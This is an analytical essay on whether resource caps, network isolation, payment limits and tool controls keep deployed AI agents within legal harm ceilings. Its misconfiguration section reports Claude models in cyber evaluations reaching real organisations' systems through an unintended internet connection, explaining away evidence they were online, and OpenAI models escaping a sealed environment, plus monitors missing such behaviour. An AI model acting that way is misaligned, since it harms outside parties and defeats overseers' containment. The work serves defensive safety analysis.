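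Aiming the law at the model does not make it simple to administer either. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, calls the model a poor regulatory target because powerful systems now combine several models with other software and draw some of their capabilities from the computing that runs them. It also criticizes rules about use, which can burden developers indirectly by raising their customers' costs and discouraging adoption of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their own view makes responsibility "extremely messy". The developer would answer for safety if it were a property of the model, but if it depends on the deployment, neither the developer nor the deployer can easily demonstrate it alone.

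*Safety Cases* rates inability arguments as strong evidence but predicts that they will stop working as models improve, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably also have some of the dangerous capabilities. A law that required the model claim would then amount to a ban on the most capable general-purpose models, which ControlAI might welcome but a legislature that wanted only careful deployment would not.

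Premise 1 looks weakest where a law restricts development, as ControlAI's proposal does. Sharkey and colleagues observe that while a language model trains on a fixed body of text, it can do almost nothing except predict the next piece of that text. Its contextual and reachable capabilities stay very small, while its absolute capabilities may grow a great deal. A developer could therefore make the deployment claim truthfully every day of a training run and still finish with weights that would be dangerous if anyone else obtained them.

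## Why resource caps limit the amount of harm but not its severity

If the law covers only what a deployed system can do, the argument for external limits depends on premise 2, that every harmful effect requires compute, money, network access or credentials, so limiting these keeps harm below the legal ceiling. But a compute quota or spending cap limits only how many actions an agent can take, not which ones, as network isolation and credentials do. An agent can therefore stay within its quota and cap and still exceed the ceiling if a single action is harmful enough.

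### The number of actions and the harm from each

Let N be the number of actions an agent takes in some period, and let s be the most harm that any one of them can add. The total harm H then obeys

H ≤ N × s

If the agent has a budget of C and every action costs at least c, it can take at most C/c actions, so

H ≤ (C/c) × s

Halving the budget halves this bound. But s does not depend on C, so any budget that allows even one action leaves the bound at s or higher. If s already exceeds the legal ceiling, a budget cap can help only by preventing the agent from acting at all.

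Actions can combine, as when McCann's agent leaked a database record through its browser, so s has to be the harm an action can add given everything the agent has already done. The value of c has to be the smallest amount of the resource that any action uses, because an average would understate N. Counting actions is harder if an agent can run code, because a model can write a script that sends a thousand emails using about the same resources as a script that sends one. The agent's owner must then either count the emails as they leave the mail server or treat everything a script can do as a single action with a very large s.

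At an assumed $0.05 per action, the invoice agent's daily budget of $500 buys 10,000 actions. If each action could release a payment of $10,000, the agent could pay out $100 million a day. The bank's limit of 40 payments a day caps the direct loss at $400,000, and the computing budget does not lower that figure. To get the same protection from the budget alone, the firm would have to cut it to $2 a day, which would barely cover reading the invoices.

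If the firm removed only the $10,000 limit on each payment, a single five-cent action could empty the account, and the daily limit of 40 payments would not prevent it. If the firm instead removed only the daily limit, the agent could empty the account through repeated payments of up to $10,000. The firm therefore needs both limits, just as US market-access rules, which cover automated trading, restrict both single orders and totals.

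The figure of $0.05 is also uncertain, because a firm can't determine it from list prices alone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight reasoning models, which generate intermediate text before they answer, on nine kinds of task. In 21.8% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower listed price cost more to use, up to 28 times more. Gemini 3 Flash had a listed price 78% below that of GPT-5.2 but cost 22% more to use across all the tasks. This happened mainly because models differ greatly in how much intermediate text they produce. A firm that calculated N from list prices could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

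### Harms that grow with resources and harms that don't

Premise 2 works best for harms that depend on volume, and fraudulent messages are the simplest case. If each message has a small chance of deceiving somebody, cutting the budget to a tenth would cut the number of victims to roughly a tenth.

In a brute-force search, only a correct guess does harm, but that harm may be great. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, so an agent limited to 10,000 guesses has a 1% chance of finding it. A tighter cap lowers that chance but doesn't reduce the harm a correct guess does. If the agent gets another 10,000 guesses every day and the code never changes, it will find the code within 100 days.

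Training a new model takes far more computing than either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that a training run of 10^22 FLOP takes about a week on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt work towards superintelligence. If an agent could rent such chips for $2.50 an hour each, the run would cost about $6,700, and an agent with $500 a day could pay for it in two weeks. A run of 10^24 FLOP, a hundred times larger, would take it more than three and a half years to pay for. The cap therefore does limit training, although its effect has to be judged over months rather than days.

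Other harms need almost no resources:

- An agent with permission to delete a customer database needs one command.
- An agent that can read patient records and send email can disclose them in one message, and nobody can retrieve the copies.
- An agent connected to a drug pump can set a fatal dose with one instruction.

These actions do need compute, money or credentials, as premise 2 says, but the compute costs a fraction of a cent. Other safeguards limit the severity, such as a recent database backup or a maximum dose set in the pump.

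Harm from written instructions is harder to cap. If a system explains to a competent chemist how to make a nerve agent, the chemist supplies the laboratory, money and time, so the system's own budget does not indicate how large the harm could be. Similarly, on a smaller scale, the invoice agent could persuade an employee to make a transfer by hand.

Caps do make rare accidents less likely. Suppose each action independently has a one-in-a-million chance of going catastrophically wrong. At 10,000 actions a day, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 97%, and at 1,000 a day it is about 31%. That difference would matter to an insurer, but a firm whose system has a 31% annual chance of catastrophe has not shown that the system *cannot* exceed the ceiling. The calculation also assumes that mistakes happen at random, whereas somebody who had taken control of the agent would choose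 the worst action first.

### Capability also depends on compute

The argument so far treats s as fixed, but a defender of caps can reasonably reply that the harm one action can do depends partly on the system's capability, which depends on compute. A system with too little compute to find a flaw in the bank's software can't exploit it, however many payments the flaw would have let it release. If this is right, s is a function of the budget, s(C), and a lower cap reduces both terms of the bound.

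There is plenty of evidence that spending more on a problem gets better answers. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) reports that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. It also estimates that roughly half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, is associated with higher spending per run.

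METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, treats an agent's score on a set of tasks as a function of the money spent (METR, 2026). One of its measures is the least an agent must spend to reach a given score. A regulator could use this measure to estimate the least an agent must spend to break into a well-defended network, for example, and then set the cap well below that amount.

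A cap also makes a system easier to test, because evaluators can spend up to the cap and measure what the system can do at that limit. Without a cap, they can't be sure that another thousand dollars wouldn't have produced a dangerous result. Evaluators often report a model's score at the point where more spending stops improving it, but METR notes that this score is not well defined if the improvement never stops. Making testing easier is probably the best use of a spending cap in a safety case.

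A spending cap meant to keep an agent below a dangerous score has to cover total spending on each problem. An agent that saves its notes can resume a problem the next morning, so a budget of $500 a day may put $15,000 into a single problem over a month. The cap also has to be set for a particular agent, because a better model, or better software around the same model, can reach the dangerous score for less. Even then, the cap addresses only harms that require skill, which excludes harms such as deleting a database.

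### Proposed caps on training and inference

Caps on training compute avoid some of these difficulties. A training cap is an external limit on the developer, but because it applies while the developer is making the model, it may also make the model intrinsically bounded.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes hard caps on the computing used to train and run AI models in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. The total computing behind any model's output could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, more than anyone had used to train a system at the time. The rate of computing during inference, when a trained model is running, could not exceed 10^20 FLOP per second, which Aguirre roughly converts to about 100,000 H100 chips working together.

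Aguirre's reasons are mostly practical. Anyone can copy or alter software at almost no cost, but advanced chips are scarce, expensive and made by very few companies. Computing can also be counted, and chips could even do the counting themselves, by performing a licensed amount of work and then stopping until someone grants permission for more.

How much a compute cap achieves depends on what counts towards it. In the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, the total includes every computation that could have affected the output, such as data preparation and fine-tuning, but excludes discarded trial models. A distilled model's total also includes the computing that went into the larger model it learned from. Without that rule, a developer could train a system far above the cap, distil it into a small one and report only the small one.

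The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets much lower limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and further training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Groups of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in monitored facilities. A group just small enough to escape monitoring would need about two years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), addressed to the governments preparing for the UK's AI Safety Summit, also recommends a cap of 10^24 FLOP, above which only one international institution could develop AI.

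Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than the one Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose, partly because Aguirre wants caps to stop runaway superintelligence and relies on liability and licensing for less powerful systems. Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and doubts that a cap would prevent seriously disruptive systems unless it were quite low. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capability directly, but they note that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. They set their cap slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, because they expect models below that scale not to be dangerous with 2025 algorithms.

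The link between a training cap and the severity of harm is an observation about past models. It is reasonable evidence, and it may be enough for a treaty that has to set a threshold. But a developer that had to show what its system cannot do would need more than a record that training used 9 × 10^23 FLOP, because two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in what they have learned.

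The MIRI draft also does not restrict inference, which is what matters most for a law about deployment. The researchers say that if someone has already trained a system that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also need more invasive measures to control its use.

### How a fixed cap loosens

A cap stated in FLOP allows more capability every year, because developers find ways to get the same performance from less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would permit after two years what would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP at the start. After a little more than six years, it would permit what would have taken 10^27 FLOP, which is Aguirre's limit. To keep the same limit on capability, the group of 16 chips that can go unmonitored would have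 to shrink to about five after one year and to one or two after two years.

Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. For these reasons the MIRI draft restricts research into better algorithms as well as training. It would also let the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the governing council agreed to keep it. Aguirre's international agency could also lower the caps to compensate for better algorithms.

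The threefold figure may not apply equally to every cap. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an analysis that accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the scale of training contributed a factor of 2,700, leaving only about 2.6 for improvements that help at any scale. If that is right, a very low cap, such as a limit on small groups of chips, would loosen slowly because small training runs miss most of the gains. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would loosen faster, since a run of that size is large enough to benefit from much of what developers learned in those years.

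A dollar cap also loosens because chips get cheaper and providers compete on price. Estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that the price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score, and by a factor of 40 a year for GPT-4's performance on a set of science questions. Gundlach and colleagues counted all the tokens a model used on a test as well as the price of each token, and found a slower fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attribute a factor of about three to better algorithms.

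Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* covers the newest large estimate, from a 2026 report by Emberson and Roodman at Epoch AI. They estimate that the cost of a given level of performance fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of the same report, gives the example of OpenAI's o3, which reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond at $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at $0.0004 a question. The invoice agent's $500 would have bought about 1,700 answers from o3 and 1.25 million from GPT-5.6 Luna.

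Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Zhu's index of listed prices per token, adjusted for the capability of the models on sale, fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Zhu's data can't show whether the price per completed task, which is the price that matters for N, rose or fell. The current version of the paper withdraws an earlier result on this question.

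This is less of a contradiction than it seems, because Emberson and Roodman follow whichever model reaches a given score most cheaply, while Zhu averages over the whole market. Zhu also has only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses per task, from summer 2026, and applies it to all earlier months. The per-task data include only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so, as Zhu says, they can't be used to test the 13-fold figure.

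The estimates have very different consequences for the invoice agent. The table below shows how many actions per day the same $500 would buy after one year if the cost of an action fell at each rate, compared with 10,000 at the start. The rows for Zhu assume that each action keeps using the same number of tokens.

| Estimate | What it follows | Actions after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu, same models | listed prices of models already on sale | about 10,700 |
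| Zhu, adjusted for capability | listed prices across the market | about 17,000 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | cheapest ways to reach a test score | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| Emberson and Roodman, in Pplware | cheapest way to reach a test score | about 130,000 |

A firm that keeps the same model is close to the case in the first row, though it may do somewhat better than list prices suggest. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that providers' revenue per token from agents is falling, partly because they can reuse earlier processing of the same text and partly because they send agents' requests to cheaper models. The cap loosens mostly when someone switches to a newer model. The firm should therefore recalculate N in its safety case whenever the model changes, even if the budget stays at $500.

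The cheapest-route estimates are safer for planning a legal ceiling, because the ceiling applies to the most a system could do. However, these estimates draw on only three years of data, and developers may train models specifically for well-known tests. The fall also slows, from about 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new to 32% two years later.

Toby Ord, a philosopher, has argued that when progress comes from more inference, it brings a lasting cost each time someone uses the system. If so, a spending cap would keep the newest capabilities out of reach for a long time. Epoch AI replies that the costs are real but don't last, partly because developers can train small models on the step-by-step reasoning of large ones. Gundlach and colleagues have evidence for both claims. The cost of running the best current models rises by 3 to 18 times a year, while the cost of matching last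 year's best model falls. A fixed budget therefore only delays an agent's access to a new capability.

The delay may be short for software work. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the length of tasks AI systems can complete at least half the time for less than a set fraction of what a person would cost. For fractions from a quarter down to one thirty-second, it found that progress was just as fast under a fixed fraction. These caps rose with task length because a person costs more for a longer task, so they were looser than a fixed cap of $500. Even so, a legislature shouldn't expect a spending cap to keep s constant for more than a year or two.

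The bank's limits still cap payments at $400,000, or forty payments of $10,000, whether an action costs five cents or a hundredth of a cent, and whichever model chooses the payments. A firm that wants to cap harm should count and limit the payments, messages or deletions themselves, at the service that carries them out. The computing budget is still useful, mainly because it stops a faulty agent from running up a large bill.

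## Misconfigured limits

The bank's limit of 40 payments a day protects the firm only if somebody has entered 40 in the right field for the right account. Premise 3 of the argument for external limits is that they are in force as specified. A misconfiguration is a difference between the limit specified and the limit in force, and it can happen without an attacker or a clever model. Someone might type 400 instead of 40, attach the firewall rule to the wrong machine, or copy Google's sample code for cutting off billing and leave it in simulation mode.

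People usually notice quickly when a limit is too tight, because the agent stops working and somebody complains. If the limit is too loose, the agent keeps paying invoices and nothing looks wrong, so the mistake lasts until someone checks the setting or a payment goes through that the limit should have blocked.

### What the cloud security figures measure

The most useful figure for premise 3 would be the share of deployments whose limits differ from their specification. Nobody appears to have measured it, and the figures people quote instead measure other things.

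The best-known figure comes from Gartner, a research and advisory firm, which predicted that the customer would be at fault in 99% of cloud security failures through 2025 (Panetta, 2019, *Is the Cloud Secure?*). Gartner had earlier forecast 95% by 2020, according to TechRadar's *The public cloud is not safe*, and at least 95% through 2022 (Gartner, 2018). Panetta gives no data or method for the 99%. Anton Chuvakin, a former industry analyst, endorsed it in Security Boulevard's *Is Your Fate In the Cloud?* (2021) because "it feels right", so his endorsement reflects experienced judgement rather than measurement.

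Even if accurate, the 99% figure would measure only customers' share of the blame for failures, not how many deployments fail. Chuvakin points out that customers could lower the percentage by choosing an incompetent provider, which would cause more of the failures itself. The forecast does support the modest conclusion that a firm can't rely on its cloud provider's good security to make up for its own bad settings.

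Misconfiguration and inadequate change control ranked fifth on the 2026 list of top cloud threats from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, according to Campus Technology's *CSA's Top Cloud Threats* (2026). A working group drew up 23 issues, and 507 security professionals rated the importance of each from 1 to 10. Misconfiguration and inadequate change control averaged 7.77. It had ranked first in 2024, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Emerges as an Attack Enabler and Target* (2026).

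This drop doesn't show that misconfiguration has become rarer. Respondents rated importance, not frequency, and the scores ranged only from 7.95 for the top issue to 7.45 for the eleventh. The categories also overlap. The Alliance puts misconfigured trust relationships and excessive permissions under identity and access management, which ranked first, and lists misconfiguration as a common cause of two other threats near the bottom of the list. It also says that misconfiguration has spread to the services that host AI models and to the permissions of AI agents.

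The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, from the telecoms company Verizon, covers 22,624 confirmed breaches from the year to October 2025. Almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, insurers and law enforcement agencies, helped to collect the data. Verizon puts 1,750 of the breaches, about 8%, in a category for employees' errors. Misconfiguration was one of the three most common errors, along with sending data to the wrong recipient and losing it.

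Verizon defines misconfiguration narrowly, as putting a data store on the internet without proper access controls. A spending cap with an extra zero or a firewall that let an agent out would not count unless data leaked as a result. Misconfiguration in this sense can therefore account for less than 8% of breaches while Gartner blames customers for 99% of failures.

The trend is also unclear. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) shows the share of breaches due to errors falling from 25% to 12% to 8% over three editions, but the full report says that errors caused breaches slightly more often than in the previous year. Both could be true if breaches due to errors increased but total breaches increased faster, and Verizon does warn that its sample may overrepresent very common attacks such as ransomware.

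In an appendix to the full report, the risk specialist Tony Martin-Vegue cautions readers against treating its percentages as probabilities. The percentages cover only organisations that suffered a breach, noticed it and ended up in the data. A firm whose firewall has been open for a year without incident isn't included, so the 8% doesn't measure how many firewalls are open. Verizon adds that security researchers are usually the ones who find exposed data stores, and that it doesn't know how often someone with worse intentions has copied the data first.

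### Capital One

Two limits failed together at Capital One, a large American bank, in 2019. According to the FBI's July 2019 criminal complaint, a misconfigured firewall let an outsider's commands reach a server that the bank rented from a cloud provider. The outsider used that server to obtain the credentials of a role that, judging by its name, was meant for the firewall. Those credentials allowed the outsider to list more than 700 folders of the bank's data and copy from some of them. The bank said the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

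An auditor with a checklist could have ticked off both the firewall and the credential system. But the firewall accepted traffic it should have refused, and a role meant for a narrow task could read customers' records. The intrusion took place in March, and the bank did not learn of it until July 17, when a stranger wrote to its address for reporting security problems.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Capital One $80 million in August 2020. Its consent order found that the bank had not set up effective risk assessment before it began moving its systems to the cloud, around 2015, and that its internal auditors had then failed to identify numerous weaknesses. Capital One had a federal regulator and far more security staff than most firms that will run an invoice agent, so a smaller firm has no obvious reason to expect better results from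 good intentions alone.

### Offline tests that were online

A similar mistake has since affected limits on AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes tests of how well its Claude models can attack computers. In each test, the model is placed in a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a piece of secret information from another machine on the network. An outside company, Irregular, provided the environments where the incidents occurred. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines had a live internet connection.

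Anthropic attributes the error to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew that the connection was open. The models could use it without defeating any barrier, unlike OpenAI's models in an incident disclosed nine days earlier, which exploited an unknown flaw to escape a sealed environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations. Four of the six runs reached a database holding several hundred rows of one organisation's production data.

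The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and the fault went unnoticed for around three months. Anthropic started its review on July 23, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on July 27. When it published its account, it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had detected the activity.

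Anthropic's first review missed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the company disclosed in a later alignment assessment (a study of whether the models behaved as their developer intends). This brought the total to seven runs. The first review had relied on an AI agent to search the records, and the agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found them in August, about seven months after the incident, while gathering material for METR, which is to carry out an independent investigation. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as severe. All four incidents happened in environments built by the same partner.

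A model broke into something in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate does not measure how often network isolation failed, because it leaves out runs in which a connection was wrongly open but the model broke into nothing. The relevant number for premise 3 is how many environments had an open connection when they should have had none, and the July disclosure does not include it. The failures were also not independent, since they came from one misunderstanding with one supplier.

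Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After further study, it concluded that the models had also explained away evidence that they were on the real internet, which it considered biased reasoning, and had pursued the task recklessly. It still believes that the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. Working isolation would therefore probably have been enough here, even for models that behaved badly. The sentence in the prompt saying the models were offline could not replace isolation, because it described a limit that did not exist. It may also have done harm, since a model told it is offline has a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise.

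Anthropic's own test environments had faults, as Irregular's did. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published a month after the first disclosure, reports that the company checked its environments and found various misconfigurations that models had made use of, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic had also accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries hard to avoid, and traced this to several misconfigurations in its training software. Anthropic says that in the July incidents it had largely relied on "a single layer of defense", meaning the configuration of the environment. It had switched off the safeguards that normally accompany its released models to measure what the models could do without them.

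### One limit or two

The obvious remedy is to add a second limit, so that one mistake does not leave the system without a working limit. How much this helps depends on whether the same mistake can disable both.

Suppose that each deployment has a probability p of a misconfigured limit, and that mistakes in different deployments are independent. The chance of at least one failure among n deployments is

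1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 1,000 deployments independently has a 0.5% chance of a faulty limit, an illustrative figure, the chance that at least one is faulty is 99.3%. On average, five would be. A single firm might accept a risk of 0.5%, but a legislature has to consider all 1,000 firms, especially if one failure could be catastrophic. To bring the chance of any failure down to 1%, the fault rate would have to be about one in 100,000. An inspector would need to examine roughly 300,000 installations without finding a fault to be 95% confident of a rate that low.

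A second limit with the same failure rate reduces the risk if either limit alone would prevent the harm. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail in one deployment is 0.5% of 0.5%, or one in 40,000. Across 1,000 deployments, the chance that both fail in the same deployment at least once drops to about 2.5%.

Firms don't usually set up their limits independently. One engineer may write a template that configures both the firewall and the credential for every new agent, and a mistake in the template can loosen both. If p is the chance that the first limit has failed, and q is the chance that the second has failed given that the first has, then the chance that both fail in one deployment is p × q. The table shows this chance for different values of q, with p fixed at 0.5%.

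| Chance that the second limit has failed if the first has | Chance that both fail somewhere in 1,000 deployments |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (independent) | 2.5% |
| 10% | 39% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 100% (always fail together) | 99% |

If half of all firewall mistakes come from a template that also sets the credential, q is about 50%, and the second limit only lowers the chance of at least one failure from 99% to 92%. Buying a different product for the second limit doesn't solve this if the same person configures both limits from the same mistaken idea of what the agent needs.

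Two safeguards can also share a weakness when one of them relies on information from the model. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring tools would have caught the incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated, but tools that block actions while the model is working caught such behaviour reliably.

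A firm might rely on the model's good conduct as the second limit. In simulated reruns of one incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. With q at 30%, the chance of at least one double failure in 1,000 deployments would still be 78%. However, these models had been instructed to attack something, so q is presumably much lower for an agent that processes invoices.

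Sharing a template across firms has different effects from sharing one between two limits. If all 1,000 firms copied a single template with a 0.5% chance of containing an error, instead of configuring their limits separately, the chance of any failure would fall from 99% to 0.5%, but an error would expose all 1,000 firms at once. The average number of failures is five either way. If one failure would be a catastrophe, a single template is much safer, and experts could examine it far more thoroughly than they could 1,000 separate installations. For ordinary payment fraud, an insurer might well prefer five scattered losses to a small chance of a thousand simultaneous ones.

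### Testing the limits that are in force

A defender of external limits can reply that nobody has to rely on average rates, because misconfiguration is easy to test for and correct. A firm can check whether its firewall blocks an unlisted host by trying to connect to one. It knows what should happen and sees the result within seconds, whereas a developer looking for a hidden ability in a model may not know what to look for. The reply is largely right, and how quickly Anthropic found its first three incidents supports it.

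But the test has to be very good. Suppose all 1,000 firms test one limit each and repair every fault they find. If the test catches 90% of faults, the chance that at least one firm still has a faulty limit is 39%. If it catches 99%, the chance is about 5%.

Firms also have to act on what they find. Verizon found that half of the weak passwords and misconfigured permissions in suppliers' cloud accounts took almost eight months to fix. Anthropic reports that when its automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms and left the environments in use. A legal requirement to test would therefore be more effective if the agent could not run until someone had fixed the fault and repeated the test.

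Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify the network configuration before every evaluation. By default, the environment should connect only to the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service should stay outside the environment. Before the runs begin, the organisation should have the model under test look for weaknesses, first by reading the configuration and then by trying to get out. This check should take place under close human supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sealed environment. The prompt should also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than claim that it has no access.

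For the invoice agent, a test would have to attempt what the limits forbid. It isn't enough to confirm that the agent can still pay a listed supplier, since that would also be true with no limits at all. Working from the agent's own machine and with its own credentials, the tester should at least:

- try to reach hosts that are not on the list, by name and by numerical address, and check whether lookups of unlisted names leave the network
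- ask each allowed host to do something outside the specification, such as running a web search on the developer's servers
- make 40 tiny payments to a listed account that the firm controls and attempt a forty-first, then on another day attempt one payment of $10,001 and one to an unlisted payee
- send paid requests until the gateway refuses one, and check the provider's bill to confirm that the total stayed within $500
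- try to change each of these limits.

The payment tests should use the live account. A bank's practice system may have different settings, and a pass there would not show that the real limits are in force.

The tester also needs to get the expected results from the safety case, not from the settings. A tester who copies the list of allowed hosts from the firewall and then confirms that the firewall enforces it will miss any wrong entry in the list. For the same reason, the person who configured the limits shouldn't be the only one who writes the test.

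When two companies are involved, they need to agree on one written specification first. Anthropic wrote the prompt and its partner provided the machines, so each could have checked its own part against its own understanding and found nothing wrong. The developer of the invoice model and the firm that uses it could make the same mistake with web search if each assumed the other had switched it off.

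Passing the check is evidence about the settings only at the time of the test, so Anthropic wants it repeated before each evaluation. Each run in its four incidents involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. An invoice agent might run for years without a natural point for retesting, like the start of an evaluation.

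## New tools and data connections after approval

An invoice agent that passes every test in January may have different tools by June. Suppose someone in accounts wants it to read supplier emails. The IT department agrees, adds the mail service to the firewall's list of allowed services and issues a key. The quota, budget, firewall and payment limits all still work as configured, but the agent can now reach a mail service it couldn't reach when the firm wrote its safety case.

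Integration drift is the growth of what a deployment can reach as people add tools, data connections and permissions after approval. It differs from misconfiguration, where the limit in force isn't the one specified. If an administrator meant to open one mailbox and opened all of them, comparing the setting with the specification would reveal the mistake. That comparison wouldn't reveal drift if somebody had updated the specification along with the setting. Drift also differs from a change in the model's behaviour. An agent that starts misreading decimal points may pay the wrong amounts, but it can't reach anything new.

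Premise 4 of the argument for external limits is that they stay in force as the deployment changes. Even if they do, the conclusion can be false, because a new tool may let the agent do harm that none of the original limits covers. In January the firm showed that E(M, D) lies within B, the set of permitted effects, but by June it is running a different D, which that result does not cover. The argument therefore needs a stronger premise 4, that the limits still keep the system's effects within B after every change.

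### How an agent gets a new tool

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A supplier runs or distributes an MCP server, which is a program that offers one or more tools. The agent's software gets a list of tools from the server, with a plain-language description of each tool and the inputs it takes, and passes the list to the model. When the model calls a tool, the software sends the call to the server, which carries it out.

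Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) explain in *MCP-Eco* that adding a server can take only a few lines in a configuration file. They also point out that the model selects tools by reading their descriptions, so a supplier who rewords a description can change what the agent does.

If a new tool needs a host that isn't on the firm's firewall list, a person has to approve the request. But a tool that works through a host already on the list can be added without this approval.

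Firms have far more tools to choose from than they did in early 2025. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, counted about 4,900 public MCP tools in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over 16 months. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026. These figures describe what developers publish and download, and the growth would not affect a firm that added nothing.

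### Five routes to wider reach

A new connector, such as the one for supplier email, is the easiest route to notice, because somebody has to install it.

A wider permission is less visible. Suppose the firm lets the agent edit supplier records for a week while several suppliers change banks, and nobody withdraws the permission afterwards. *CreepScope* (2026) calls this privilege creep, meaning that an agent can still use authority after the last step that justified it. In one of its tests, a small model, Qwen2 7B, chose the tools in a simulated mail task, and the researchers injected an attempt to send a message after the need to send had passed. The message went out in all nine runs with lasting permissions and in none of the three where permissions expired step by step. The test's design nearly guarantees this result, since an expired permission can't be used, but the test does show what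 a leftover permission allows.

Leftover permissions are probably common. A user study in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) found that people still give agents more access than the agents need. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes Michael and Roesner's comparison of five commercial agents, which found that users often had to either approve many requests by hand or let a language model decide, with little transparency. Neither option gives anyone a reason to withdraw a permission later.

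A supplier can also change a tool remotely. Suppose the company behind the accounting system adds a function that emails reports to any address. The firm's firewall already allows connections to that system's host. If the agent's key covers every action in the system, the agent can now send email without anyone at the firm changing anything. If the key lists permitted actions by name, the agent cannot use the new function until someone adds it to the list. A key that lists actions therefore protects against such changes much better than a firewall that lists hosts.

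The firm may not hear about the change either. According to *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, current agent software doesn't alert users when a tool's definition changes. A supplier can also change the code behind a tool without changing its definition.

When an upstream provider replaces the model, the change fits the definition less well, because nobody adds a tool or a permission. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* notes that third parties may update a model without notice, so a system's owner can't assume that the approved configuration will stay the same. How much this widens the system's reach depends on its tools. A better model still can't release a forty-first payment in a day. But if the agent has a tool that runs code, its reach depends on the code the model can write, and a more capable model may find a way past a restriction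 that stopped the old one.

Some upstream changes affect only behaviour. *EPC* (2026) reports that one measurement of GPT-4o's preferences as an evaluator reversed between May and June 2026. This is weak evidence that OpenAI changed anything, because the researchers accessed the model through other companies' gateways and didn't repeat the test with OpenAI directly. Even if OpenAI changed the model, the shift in preferences would count as integration drift only if it let the system reach something new.

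A second agent can extend the first one's reach even if nobody changes the first one's settings. Suppose the firm sets up another agent, with its own credentials, to answer suppliers' emails, and both agents use the same task list. An outsider's message can now reach the invoice agent through the list, and information from the accounting system can get out the same way.

Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two agents can reach a forbidden outcome together even if neither can reach it alone. In the proof, one agent has capability u₁, the other has u₂, and having both makes a forbidden capability f available. Each agent therefore passes its own review, but the pair can reach f. Spera, whose company has filed a provisional patent on the method, concedes that the example is deliberately minimal and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. The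 proof shows that separate approvals can't guarantee a safe combination, but it doesn't show how often they lead to an unsafe one.

### How often tools change

No one seems to have published a count of how many tools or permissions a typical business adds to an agent after approving it. Tounoussi and colleagues come fairly close, with 9,200 entries from projects' configuration files that each attach a server. But their data are a snapshot, so they don't show what any project added over time, and an entry doesn't prove that anyone used the tool.

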